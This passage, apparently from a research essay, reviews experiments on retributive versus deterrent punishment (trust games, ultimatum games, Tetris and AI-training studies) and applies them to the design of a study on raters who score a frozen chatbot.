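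The comparison between better technology and lost production is somewhat ambiguous, because ending production also ends the pollution. Baron and colleagues expected believers in deterrence to charge more when the charge would end production, yet most of the respondents who distinguished between the two cases charged less, presumably to keep the product. Someone who considered both the pollution and the product might reasonably have charged the same amount in each case.

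*Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law* (Baron and Ritov, 1993) presented respondents with cases about injuries from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safer product. In the other, it would make the company more likely to stop making the product, which would leave less safe products on the market. Anyone who cares about future patients has a clear reason to lower the penalty in the second version. The text described these effects, so respondents could not have misjudged them. Most respondents, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both versions.

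Respondents may not believe such a description, or may be reluctant to treat two similar companies differently when they see them side by side. Carlsmith and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who said they supported the death penalty because it deters were given evidence, meant to be incontrovertible, that it does not. They did not change their position. Deterrence may not have been their real reason, but they may also have doubted the evidence or wanted to make sure that murderers never kill again.

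### A company about to close

The scenario closest to a deprecated model comes from the same work on vaccines and pills. As Schkade and colleagues describe it, Baron and Ritov told respondents that the size of the penalty would not affect anyone's future behaviour, because the penalty was secret, the company had insurance, and it was about to go out of business. Respondents did not reduce the penalty. This addresses the objection about mistaken beliefs, since respondents did not need a theory of what deters to see that nothing would. The man in Shariff and colleagues' study, whose treatment had made him harmless, is a similar case.

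Each of the three details has a counterpart in rating. The company's closure corresponds to the model's withdrawal, which removes specific deterrence. Secrecy corresponds to a promise that no developer will see the scores, which removes general deterrence. Because insurance pays the penalty, the company loses about as little from it as a withdrawn model does from a low score. If raters behaved the same way, the retained share would be close to 100%.

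They might not, partly because a company consists of people. The managers who decided to sell a dangerous product still exist after the company closes, and respondents may have had them in mind when they set the penalty. When a model is withdrawn, only its developer remains, and blaming the developer is different from blaming the chatbot.

Raters who are told that a model cannot change may still penalise it in the hope of influencing the next model. Baron and Ritov's respondents did not have this reason to penalise, because a company that goes out of business usually has no successor.

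A monetary penalty can do more than deter, because someone receives the money. Baron and Ritov found that people set higher penalties when the money went to the victim than when it went to the government. Respondents who knew that a penalty would change nobody's behaviour could still want an injured patient, or the public, to have the money, but a low rating gives nobody money. The patients in these cases had also suffered physical injuries, while the rater in the drug example has caught a chatbot lying about an article and may not have been hurt.

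All but one of these differences give people a reason, which raters would lack, to keep penalising the company. The exception is the hope of influencing a successor, which gives raters a reason to penalise the model. If the experimenter removes that hope, the unreduced penalty in Baron and Ritov's scenario is better treated as an upper limit for a separate mark against the model than as a forecast.

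## Money games in which punishment cannot teach the offender

When Baron and Ritov's respondents refused to lower the penalty for a company about to close, they gave up no money, and no real company lost any. Economists and psychologists avoid both weaknesses with games played for cash, in which one player can cut the earnings of another who has behaved badly, often by giving up some earnings too. In some of these games, the offender never finds out about the cut. This hidden punishment can't teach the offender anything, because people who don't know they have lost money have no reason to change.

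People punish in secret even when they have to pay to do it, and researchers disagree about why. Some conclude that people want offenders to get what they deserve. Others agree that secret punishment is common but think that people use it mostly to even out the money, and that people who punish a wrong also want the offender to understand why they were punished.

### Fining someone who will never know

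Crockett and colleagues ran their game in Zurich with groups of three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can give to the trustee. Whatever they hand over grows to between two and six times its value. The trustee then sends nothing, a quarter or half of the money back to one of them, while a computer decides how much the other gets. Sending nothing back clearly breaks the norm that people should repay trust. The punisher then receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it to fine the trustee, who loses 2 francs for every franc spent.

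In the open condition, the trustee learns by letter whether the punisher imposed a fine and how large it was. In the hidden condition, the trustee gets no letter and can't detect a fine from their earnings, because the researchers don't tell them how much the money grew or how much of it the computer gave away. A low payment could result from slow growth, a large transfer by the computer or a fine.

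Each of the 111 punishers played 54 of these games, always with different people, so none of them could profit from teaching a trustee a lesson. The researchers deceived nobody. They had collected the bystanders' and trustees' decisions beforehand. After the session they drew one game per punisher, paid everyone according to its outcome, and mailed the trustee's money, with the letter if the punishment was open. Punishers had also passed the quiz about who would learn of a fine, so they had good reason to expect a hidden fine to stay hidden. All the punishers were men, with an average age of 23, so the results may not hold for a more varied group of raters.

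Punishers fined unfair trustees more than fair ones even in secret. Crockett and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's *d*, an effect size conventionally considered small at 0.2 and large at 0.8. When the trustee had cheated the punisher, the effect on the amount spent was 0.99 in the open condition and 0.74 in the hidden one. When the trustee had cheated the bystander, it was 0.70 and 0.47. The last figure narrowly missed statistical significance, though fairness did significantly affect whether punishers imposed a secret fine at all. Because *d* measures how clearly punishers distinguished fair from unfair trustees rather than how many francs they spent, dividing the hidden figure by the open one does not give the share of punishment that remained in secret.

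Open fines were both more common and larger than hidden ones. This may be because an open fine can deter as well as hurt, but it may also be because a trustee who reads the letter can feel ashamed or angry, which some punishers may want. Crockett and colleagues concede this second possibility. If it is correct, the hidden condition understates the retributive motive, because hiding the fine removes the shame or anger as well as the lesson.

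A few punishers fined trustees who had sent back half, and spent about the same amount doing so whether or not the trustee would find out. Some raters may also mark down good answers out of spite. Telling them that the model cannot change would probably not affect their scores, so an experimenter who shows only bad answers could mistake their spite for retribution.

### Subtracting the fines that nobody earned

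A punisher might fine a trustee for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Some people dislike seeing anyone end up richer than they are, and others enjoy reducing other people's earnings. Crockett and colleagues therefore included games in which the computer decided how much both players got back. The amounts were the same as in the other games, but the trustee was not responsible for them.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that a punisher spends 1.00 franc on a secret fine when the trustee chose to send back nothing, and 0.40 francs when the computer made that choice. The 0.40 reflects envy or spite, and only the other 0.60 is a response to what the trustee did. If the same punisher spends 1.40 and 0.40 francs on open fines, the response to the trustee's choice is 1.00 when the fine is open and 0.60 when it is secret, which is equivalent to a retained share of 60%. Without the computer's choices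 as a control, the experimenter would divide the total secret spending of 1.00 by the total open spending of 1.40 and get 71%.

When punishers were themselves the victims, they spent more on secret fines if the trustee had chosen the unfair amount than if the computer had, with an effect size of about 0.6. When the bystander was the victim, this difference appeared only for trustees who had sent back nothing. Envy and spite therefore can't explain all of the secret fines.

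The honest mistake in the rating design serves the same purpose, but imperfectly, because a trustee in the computer games did nothing, while the chatbot did make up an article, even though it admits this. Some raters may think that this deserves a penalty too, and subtracting the score for the honest mistake would hide their motive. A stricter control would show an answer in which a faulty search tool supplied the nonexistent article and the chatbot only passed it on.

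After the games, the punishers rated on 5-point scales how much each motive had guided them. Retribution averaged 1.75 and deterrence 3.06. Punishers who reported a stronger deterrence motive raised their fines more when the trustee would find out (correlation 0.42). But retribution ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with the extra amount punishers spent on secretly punishing trustees who had been unfair on purpose. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into their retributive motive or be reluctant to admit it.

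The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The published *p*-values fit a sample of about 45 people, not 111, so the correlations probably cover only part of the group. With 45 people, the result would be compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.3. The low average for retribution is harder to reconcile with the secret fines. Raters who say they gave a 1 only to improve the model could be similarly mistaken about their motives.

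### Whether the offender has to understand

Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish an offender who would never know about the punishment, both in an imaginary game and in one for real money. These results count against the worry, which they named the communication confound, that punishers may only want to express disapproval.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked 74 people recruited online what they would do, in the imaginary game, about a player who had deducted money from someone else. The real game had 180 participants, who played for tokens worth 12 cents each. Its punishers were third parties, who could deduct tokens at no cost to themselves. In both games, only some punishers faced an offender who would notice the loss.

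These samples can show that some people punish in secret, but they are too small to show that secrecy makes no difference. Only two of the five groups in the real game were punishers, with about 36 people in each if the random assignment was even. If half of each group punished, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in punishment rates would extend about 23 percentage points either way. Crockett and colleagues could detect a smaller difference because every punisher made many decisions under both conditions.

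The main evidence that people want offenders to understand comes from *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, the experiment with 1,959 recruits. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein paired people online and had one person in each pair, the allocator, divide 50 tedious tasks between the two. Both earned $1.50 however the work was split. The allocator could only leave the partner 40 or 45 tasks, but the partner didn't know that, so every partner saw a grossly unfair choice.

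Both players then got a surprise bonus of $1, and partners could cut the allocator's bonus by 50 or 90 cents at no cost to themselves. Allocators never found out about a 90-cent cut. Depending on the condition, a 50-cent cut came with no message, a note that revealed the cut, a note that also gave unfairness as the reason, or a note that added that the partner had made the decision. Partners who wanted to explain the punishment therefore had to choose the smaller cut. The analysis covers 805 partners.

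| Message that came with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| The bonus was cut | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| It was cut because of unfairness | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| The partner cut it because of unfairness | 32% | 34% | 34% |

(The shares follow from the published regression. Because of rounding, one row adds up to 99%.)

Giving the reason lowered the share of partners who chose the harsh cut by 17 percentage points but hardly changed the share who punished at all. Some partners were evidently willing to reduce the punishment by 40 cents so that the allocator would understand it. They didn't seem to want the allocator to suffer more, since partners expected the allocator to feel about as bad after a cut without a reason (−43 on a scale from −100 to 100) as after a cut with one (−44.5).

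Molnar and colleagues report very little evidence of pure retribution, which they define as a wish to make the offender suffer whether or not the offender knows why. They base this on the second row of the table, where a note that revealed the loss but not the reason made the 50-cent cut 6 points more popular, a statistically insignificant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15 points, and giving the reason added 15 points, so the data can't rule out that the wish to hurt and the wish to explain are equally strong.

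Partners were still willing to punish in secret. When no option came with a message, 63% cut the bonus. When they could have explained a smaller cut, a quarter chose the larger, secret one. The average cut was higher when every option was secret, at about 48 cents against 43 when the message gave the reason, because the explanation came only with the smaller cut.

Partners may also have explained themselves to improve the allocator's behaviour towards other people. Those who expected the 50-cent cut to have this effect were more likely to choose it. When Molnar and colleagues adjusted for this expectation, the effect of giving the reason fell only from 15 to about 12 points, so they attribute most of it to a wish to be understood. However, they measured the expectation with a single question, asked after partners had chosen. Adjusting for an imprecise measure removes only part of a motive's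 influence, so deterrence could explain a larger share of the effect.

In a preliminary study, 194 people imagined a similar situation and could combine any cut to the bonus with any message. Of the 169 who cut it, 63% gave a reason, and only 8% chose the message that revealed the loss without explaining it. But among those who took away the whole dollar, 23% sent no message. One of them treated silence as part of the punishment, writing that the offender "does not deserve an explanation".

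### How people think punishment works

Other research shows that people expect punishment to work through the offender's understanding of it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) argues that people interpret a punishment as a signal, whose meaning can differ sharply from its immediate cost. In the experiments it summarises, people sometimes preferred a punishment that cost the offender nothing, and they expected offenders to learn more when the message was easier to infer. Mott and Solomon (2025) had people predict how offenders would behave after different types of punishment. The predictions depended on which type the offender believed it was, even when the offender was mistaken.

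This evidence suggests that most people would recognise a hidden punishment as useless for teaching, which makes it harder to dismiss the secret fines as a mistake about what deters. It doesn't show why people punish, since a person can know that punishment teaches only those who understand it and still want to punish someone who won't understand it.

In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, people who took revenge felt more satisfied if the offender's reply suggested regret. But people whose partner had lost money by chance felt as satisfied as those who could take revenge. *Not revenge, but change is sweet* (Hechler, Funk and Kessler, 2023) likewise suggests that a change in the offender may satisfy victims independently of any punishment. So a rater may be pleased to hear that developers have fixed a lying chatbot, even if the rater didn't mark it down to get it fixed.

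Chicago Booth's *What Revenge Seekers Are Really After* reports that Molnar's group also analyzed nearly 100 revenge stories on the question-and-answer site Quora. The best predictor of a story's views and upvotes was whether the offender learned the reason for the punishment. Those views and upvotes came from readers rather than punishers, so the result is evidence about what people enjoy reading.

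### When the news comes late, or never reaches the punisher

In the trust game, punishers had nothing to gain from a trustee's improvement. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, studied a game in which punishers might have hoped to gain from an offender's improvement, and found that they punished no less when news of the punishment was delayed.

In the experiment, 132 people from Boston-area universities played in groups of four. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and could put some into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 token to make any of them lose 3. The computer formed new groups after each round. Some players found out every round how much they had lost to punishment.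 The others found out only their total loss, after ten rounds, and not the rounds in which it had occurred.

Punishment that free-riders don't learn about until later can't make them contribute more in the next few rounds. Yet the share of players who punished in a given round was about 13 percentage points higher when free-riders would learn of the punishment late rather than immediately, and players also spent slightly more on punishment. (One summary sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but its data tables and the rest of the text support the direction given here.) Delayed punishment also tracked contributions more closely. Someone who contributed 10 tokens less than the rest of the group received about 1 extra deduction point when the news was immediate and 2.2 when it was delayed.

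The increase is less certain than the absence of a decrease. The 2,400 decisions compared come from only six sessions, and players found out every round in only two of them. Contributions were unusually low in two sessions held on the same day, one of each kind, which suggests that the particular group of players mattered a lot. Fudenberg and Pathak have no explanation for the increase and say that it would first have to appear in other settings.

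They interpret their results as evidence that people enjoy punishing, where enjoyment includes anger and a desire for retribution. But the punished players eventually found out what they had lost. Someone who had contributed almost nothing for ten rounds could guess why, and could behave better in the next ten or outside the laboratory. The equivalent for raters would be a message that their scores will train the model only after the study is over. That message removes any benefit to the raters themselves, but the penalty could still change the model.

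*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* studied ignorance in the punisher instead. Participants played a similar game once, in groups of four, with €4 each. Half of the groups knew they would later see how much the other players regretted their contributions and what those players would contribute next time, while the other half knew they would not. The researchers reasoned that people who punish to get results would punish more if they expected to see those results. Among the 203 participants who had understood the game, this expectation made no difference to how much they punished.

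The result is only weak support for a retributive motive. About 70% of participants punished nobody, probably because contributions were high and there was little to punish, which left little room for a difference between the conditions to appear. Afterwards, 28 people in the group without feedback answered wrongly when asked whether they had received it, against 4 in the other group. The researchers suspect the question was confusing, but some of the 28 may have been expecting feedback when they decided. People who want an offender to improve also don't necessarily need to watch it happen. Punishment could change behaviour equally in both conditions, so the experiment resembles promising some raters a report on how the model turned out, rather than telling them that the model is frozen.

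### A dispute over what counts as retribution

Although their conclusions differ, both groups of researchers found that many people punish offenders who will never know, and that many also value being understood. They differ mainly in how they classify a secret cut. Crockett and colleagues define the retributive motive as a wish to inflict damage, and losing money is damage even to someone who doesn't notice it. For Molnar and colleagues, a retributive punisher wants the offender to feel bad. Partners expected an allocator who unknowingly lost 90 cents to feel neither good nor bad, so Molnar and colleagues attributed the secret 90-cent cut, which 43% chose, to a concern for the fair distribution of money.

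People can want a penalty because it is deserved even if the offender neither suffers nor understands. Their motive depends on whether they are responding to the wrong or to the unequal earnings. The computer-controlled games test this, but Molnar and colleagues had no equivalent. Their allocators had done 5 or 10 tasks for the same pay as partners who had done 40 or 45, so a partner could have cut the allocator's bonus just to make the deal more even. The experiment could have separated the two explanations if some of the partners had known that a computer had divided the work.

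Other features of the designs may also explain the different results. Punishers in Zurich paid for their fines, which probably deterred people with only a mild wish to punish, while the American partners paid nothing. Nobody in the trust game had to choose between severity and an explanation, so it couldn't measure how much people would give up to be understood. It could only show that they spent more when the trustee would find out. Each punisher in Zurich also saw both open and hidden games, which may have drawn attention to a difference that people who see only one version would ignore. Raters in an experiment would normally get only one message, so their penalties might change less than the fines in Zurich did.

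A wish to communicate is also hard to classify as retributive or consequence-tracking. A person may want an offender to understand so that he will behave better, or because an offender who doesn't understand hasn't fully got what he deserves. In *Punishing to Send a Message*, Ryu and Sewell (2025) defend a further possibility from legal philosophy, expressivism, which holds that a punishment is justified by expressing a fitting message. Their concern is what justifies punishment rather than what motivates it, but an ordinary rater could feel something similar and think that a lie calls for a 1 out of 5 even if nobody ever reads the score.

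*Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents a formal model in which people deciding whether to punish also consider what observers will conclude about their values. In the Zurich experiment, secret fines were hidden from the trustee but not from the researchers, who recorded every decision. A punisher who wanted to look principled to the researchers therefore had a reason to fine cheats in either condition.

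### Hidden from the model, or unable to change it

A frozen model resembles a trustee in the hidden condition, since a penalty will not change what either does next. The secret fines are therefore the best available evidence from real decisions that some raters would go on penalising a model they know is frozen. But people cannot learn from a punishment they don't know about, whereas training can change a language model without any message that a rater marked it down. A user can also tell a frozen chatbot about a bad rating without changing it.

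| | The penalty can change later behaviour | The penalty can't change later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **The offender gets the message** | Open fine in the trust game | User tells a frozen chatbot about its low score |
| **The offender gets no message** | Low score used to train a live model | Hidden fine in the trust game, or low score for a frozen model |

The trust game compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Telling raters that a model is frozen compares the bottom left with the bottom right, so the drop from open to hidden fines can't serve as a forecast of the drop in raters' penalties. If punishers paid more for open fines because they wanted to deter, the frozen-model message should lower penalties too, because it removes the same reason. If they paid more because they wanted to be understood, the message should make little difference. A score given to a live model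 explains nothing to it either, so raters would lose nothing that they had before. (Raters who imagine training as a kind of telling-off might feel that they had lost something.)

An experimenter could test the missing condition by having some raters type their verdict into the chat after scoring. A frozen chatbot may well apologise. If raters who can rebuke it then use the separate mark less often, they probably wanted a response more than they wanted the model to lose marks. The apology could also make them more lenient for other reasons, so the experimenter would need a comparison group in which the chatbot apologises before anyone has complained.

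The trust game also suggests that the penalty depends on whom the chatbot lied to. Punishers imposed heavier secret fines for unfairness towards themselves than for unfairness towards the bystander, but the increase from secret to open fines did not differ significantly between the two cases. A rater who asked about the two drugs and was lied to is in the victim's position, while someone paid to read the transcript of another person's chat is closer to a third party. If the pattern carries over, the futility message would remove a similar number of points from both raters' penalties, but the rater who was lied to would start from a larger penalty and so have the higher retained share.

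## Experiments on people giving feedback to a learning machine

In a smaller set of experiments, participants responded to a program instead of the human trustees and allocators in the money games, and the researchers varied whether participants thought it would learn from them. Students judged a Tetris-playing program about equally often whether they thought they were teaching it or watching a recording. People who thought their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers of money than people who had heard nothing about training, and they kept doing so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything. The researchers attributed this persistence to habit. It resembles a penalty that continues after people learn it is futile, but a comparison with people who never trained an AI makes an ordinary retributive motive an unlikely explanation.

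### Teaching a program or critiquing a recording

In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues had students at the University of Texas at Austin train a program to play Tetris, a puzzle in which the player fits falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear. The program placed each piece, and the student pressed one key to approve of the placement or another to disapprove. Students could press repeatedly for emphasis, so each placement got a score between −4 and 4. The program learned from these scores to predict how the student would score any placement, and it chose the placement with the highest predicted score.

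Twenty-seven students knew that the program was learning from them. The researchers told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a program learning, but in fact used their scores to train programs too. A recording is a good way to convince raters that their feedback has no effect, because they don't need to understand machine learning to see that pressing a key can't change what has already happened.

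Over 720 placements, the groups of teachers did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how many rows their programs could clear. Most of the researchers had expected the teachers to stop bothering to give feedback once the program played reasonably well, in which case people might have to be deceived into giving enough. The other researchers had expected the teachers to pay more attention and train better programs.

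Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. The hypothesis of no difference was 4.67 times as probable as its rival for the frequency of feedback, and 4.28 times as probable for the programs' performance. The rival hypothesis assigns half its prior probability to differences larger than one standard deviation, so these figures are mainly evidence against a large effect. With groups of this size, a test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

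The frequency of feedback also does not measure its harshness. A placement scored −1 and a placement scored −4 each count as one response. The researchers did not compare the severity of the two groups' scores, though approval outweighed disapproval in both groups. The programs' performance does not measure severity either. If a student had doubled every score, the program's predictions would also have doubled, and the same placement would have had the highest prediction. Knox and colleagues accept that the students' role may have changed their feedback in ways that did not affect the program's learning.

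The instructions may have encouraged both groups to behave alike. They told students which key to press if the program had made a good or a bad move, and a conscientious student could do that even when watching a recording. In a later experiment, Knox and colleagues asked students to press a key if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the program, and students responded less often. Someone watching a recording might have seen no need to punish anything. Similarly, if a rating study's guidelines tell raters to score every answer, raters told the model cannot change may keep giving low scores because they are following instructions, so those scores are not evidence of their motive for penalising.

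A badly placed Tetris piece also gives people little reason to feel that anyone deserves a penalty, because the program did not lie or cheat. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people keep judging when it is useless than that they keep punishing when it is useless.

The later Tetris experiment also tested whether a program can influence its trainer. People adjust their feedback to the learner, as the trainers of the virtual dog did, and Knox and colleagues cite research in which people changed how they spoke to a robot as its record changed. In one version of the experiment, the program was set to play worse whenever its trainer began giving feedback less often. In another, it played worse at times set by a different trainer's feedback, and in a third it always played as well as it could.

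Across all the students, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between the versions. Among students who trained a competent program, those whose program reacted to them gave somewhat more feedback than those whose program always did its best, but the groups had only 10 and 16 people, and the difference was not significant by the usual threshold. Programs that misbehaved also learned less. The researchers think the programs may have learned little from their bad moves, or the trainers may have given worse feedback because they were frustrated. If frustration was the cause, the feedback partly reflected the trainers' annoyance, as a rater's penalty might.

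### Giving up money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) measured something closer to a penalty, using the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Accepting always pays more than rejecting, but people often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total. According to a prominent theory, such offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer.

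Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, 12 from an AI and 12 from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything below $4 as unfair. At the end, participants received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer cost them little. If every amount came up equally often, a participant who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average.

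In the first experiment, 110 participants were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. A picture of a webcam and a short caption reminded them of this in each round. The other 103 were told nothing about training. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The published test statistic implies an effect size of about 0.36 for the unfair offers, which is conventionally considered between small and medium.

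Participants may have rejected unfair offers simply to earn more later. The follow-up session paid 15% of game earnings instead of 5%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn them an extra 45 cents in the round that counted toward payment. That is nine times the average cost of rejecting every unfair offer.

A second experiment removed this incentive for some participants. In it, 127 people heard that they would meet the AI they trained, 107 heard that only other people would meet it, and 101 controls again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls, with effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.7. They also rejected more offers of $4, a difference not found in the first experiment. The two training groups hardly differed. Given the number of people in each, the true difference between them on unfair offers is unlikely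 to be more than about 0.3 standard deviations.

People will therefore pay a little to change a machine that only strangers will use. This motive depends on consequences, so a message that the model is frozen should remove it. Treiman and colleagues raise a less generous explanation, that people train an AI for others in the hope that others are training one for them. They suggest testing this by having people play only once, so that nobody could return the favour. Under either explanation, participants reject offers because of what the rejections will bring about. The stakes may also matter, since people accept more unfair offers when more money is involved, and the researchers expect that large enough rewards might stop people from making the sacrifice. Raters usually lose nothing by giving a low rating, so the tiny stakes make the game more like rating in this respect.

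Unlike much earlier work, neither experiment found that participants responded differently to the AI than to other people. Treiman and colleagues suspect that the anonymous silhouettes and the online setting kept participants from getting emotionally involved. An AI has no use for money, so participants in the control group who rejected its unfair offers gave up money without making it suffer. They also hadn't been told that it would learn anything. They may have been expressing a view of what the AI deserved, or they may have treated every proposer as a person out of habit.

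The webcam picture was meant to remind people about the training, but it may also have made them feel watched, which complicates the comparison. Like the punishers in Zurich, participants may then have wanted to look principled to the researchers, whether or not the AI learned anything. Showing the control group the same picture with a caption unrelated to the training would separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of feeling watched.

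Nobody told the controls that the AI could not learn, so they should not be treated as a futile condition. People who take online studies for money may well assume that their answers will be used to train something, and a control who assumes this will behave like a trainer. Suppose people reject 70% of unfair offers when they think they are training an AI and 50% when they think they are not (both figures are invented). If a fifth of the controls assume that their choices train the AI, the control group rejects 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54%. Ignoring fair offers, the retained share then appears to be 54 / 70, or 77%, instead of the correct 50 / 70, or 71%. This error makes the motive look more retributive than it is, and it grows as more controls make the assumption.

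Participants in the training groups also had to guess how the AI would learn from them. It might have used their choices to learn what people consider fair, or to find the offers that would earn it the most. Treiman and colleagues expect people to become more punitive if they hear that the AI aims to maximise its own earnings. Raters also have to guess how the model learns if the live message in a rating experiment says only that ratings will train it. One rater may then give a 1 because a 2 seems too weak a signal, while another may assume that any low score is enough.

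### After the training stops

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five further studies with the ultimatum game. Again, people who thought their choices would train an AI proposer changed their responses to teach it fairness, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited participants to repeat the task and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time continued to respond in the changed way, and the researchers conclude that this had become a habit.

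The second message resembles the one saying that the developer has already settled the model's training data, since participants' choices never reach the AI. It does not say that the AI cannot learn, so participants could still imagine it learning from somebody else. But unlike the 2023 controls, these participants were explicitly told that the AI would not learn from their own choices.

Whether their persistence counts as habit or as retribution depends partly on which tradition the reader comes from. Psychologists often test for habit by taking away the result that an action used to bring about and checking whether the action continues. The futility manipulation takes away the result in the same way, but treats a penalty that continues as a sign of a retributive motive. Former trainers who go on rejecting unfair offers fit both descriptions. Their behaviour has to be compared with that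 of people who never trained an AI, as in this invented example:

| Share of unfair offers rejected | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Trained an AI in the first session | 65% | 62% |
| Never trained an AI | 50% | 50% |

In the second session, everyone believes, or should believe, that their choices don't train an AI. If participants were randomly assigned to train an AI or not in the first session, as they were in the 2023 experiments, both groups should contain about the same share of people who think unfairness deserves punishment. An ordinary retributive motive can therefore explain the half of unfair offers that both groups reject, but not the additional 12 points among former trainers.

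Former trainers retained 62 / 65, or 95%, of their rejections when their choices stopped training the AI, which looks like almost complete deterrence insensitivity. Comparing people who never trained an AI with active trainers gives 50 / 65, or 77%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the former trainers' earlier experience of training the AI, an effect that can't be seen by looking at that group alone.

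A rating experiment could easily make this mistake. Giving each rater both messages saves money, and starting with the live one seems natural because rating normally works that way. If a changed standard carries over from one session to the next, the live message will then inflate the penalty under the futility message. The experimenter can instead give half of the raters the futility message first, or give each rater only one message. However, raters who get the futility message first may not believe later that the model has started to learn.

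### Habit, a stricter standard or disbelief

Habit is a plausible explanation for the extra rejections, but their persistence alone is not enough to establish it. If the later sessions resembled those of 2023, which took about six minutes, participants had responded to only a dozen or so unfair offers. That is very little practice for forming an automatic habit, but it may be enough for someone to settle on a rule, such as rejecting anything under $4, and apply it next time without reconsidering it. An experimenter could distinguish the two by changing the sum or the range of offers, which would force people to work out a new rule.

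Training may instead have changed what participants considered fair. Someone who spends a session deciding which offers an AI should make could become stricter about what counts as a decent offer. That person would then reject $3 because it seems unacceptable, and would say so if asked. The motive would be retributive, even though the training task produced it. Rating guidelines could have a similar effect. Raters who have spent weeks marking down invented references so that chatbots will stop producing them may come to feel that an invented reference deserves a 1, and they would apply this view even to a model that can no longer learn.

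Kool offered another interpretation to WashU, the researchers' university. The experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences, because the mention of training made fairness more prominent. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said. But controls presumably have the same tendency, so this explains the result only if something about the training brings it out, such as the reminders about the AI or the feeling of being watched. That influence would also have to last until the second session.

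Disbelief would produce the same result without habit or retribution. Former trainers had heard in the first session that their choices would train an AI, and the same researchers now told them the opposite. In the invented example, training raised rejections by 15 points in the first session, and 12 of those points remained in the second. If 80% of former trainers did not believe the second message and went on teaching, that would account for all 12 points. People who had never trained an AI had heard no conflicting message, so disbelief would affect them less. Some participants may also have skipped the notice, and the same research group studied in 2026 who reads such notices.

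These explanations lead to different predictions, which an experimenter could check by asking participants whether they believed the message and by having a lottery choose some of the splits:

| Explanation for the extra rejections | Former trainers who believe the message | When a lottery chooses the split |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still reject more than other people | Still reject more, at least at first |
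| Stricter standard of fairness | Still reject more than other people | Reject little more, since nobody was unfair |
| Disbelief | Reject no more than other people | Reject little more, since no proposer needs a lesson |

Asking people whether they believed the message separates disbelief from the other two explanations, and the lottery separates habit from a stricter standard. Neither check is perfect, because people who say they believed the message may be trying to please the researcher, and someone who dislikes unequal splits enough will also reject $2 from a lottery. Raising the price of rejecting an offer would help detect habit, and so would charging raters for each penalty. With $5 of real money at stake instead of a few cents, an unthinking habit should weaken, while people who sincerely believe low offers deserve rejection would stop rejecting them only when it became too expensive.

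Uneven return rates could also have affected the results. Participants had to accept an invitation to the second session, and those who enjoyed teaching an AI about fairness may have been the most eager to return. The returning trainers would then have been stricter than the returning controls from the start. To rule this out, a researcher would compare only people who completed both sessions and check that the controls who returned had rejected as many offers in the first session as the controls who didn't.

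Returning trainers might also reject a $2 offer out of annoyance, even if they accepted that they could no longer teach the AI. Those who thought it was the same AI they had trained in the first session would see the offer as proof that their training had failed, which could make it more annoying than before. People who had never trained an AI would have no such history with it. The raters in the drug example could react the same way if a chatbot still invented references after weeks of their low scores, and they learned only then that its developer had frozen it.

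### When the AI learns to respond

After the 2024 studies, Treiman began follow-up experiments on the motives and strategies of people training AI, according to WashU. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role. Participants in three experiments still decided whether to accept money, but the AI they were training would later respond to proposals made either by them or by other participants in a follow-up session.

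People training an AI that will later respond to their own proposals have a selfish reason to accept every offer. If the AI learns to accept $2 out of $10, they can later propose that split and keep $8, whereas they would get nothing if it had learned to reject $2. Accepting also earns them more money immediately. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

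The result is evidence against the idea that trainers calculate their own gain. Rejecting a low offer could teach an AI proposer to make fairer offers, but it teaches an AI responder to turn down money. People rejected unfair offers in both situations, so they may not have been working out what the AI would learn. A notice about training might instead lead them to do what they think is right in general. If so, the higher rejection rates of 2023 are weaker evidence than they first appear that people were motivated by what the AI would learn.

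But participants could also have understood what they were teaching the AI and wanted to teach it. An AI that refuses unfair splits gives proposers a reason to make fair ones, and a person who cares about fairness may be willing to pay for that. Treiman and colleagues contrast intuitive responses that follow social norms with deliberate ones that aim at personal gain, which leaves out people who deliberate and then give up money to spread a norm.

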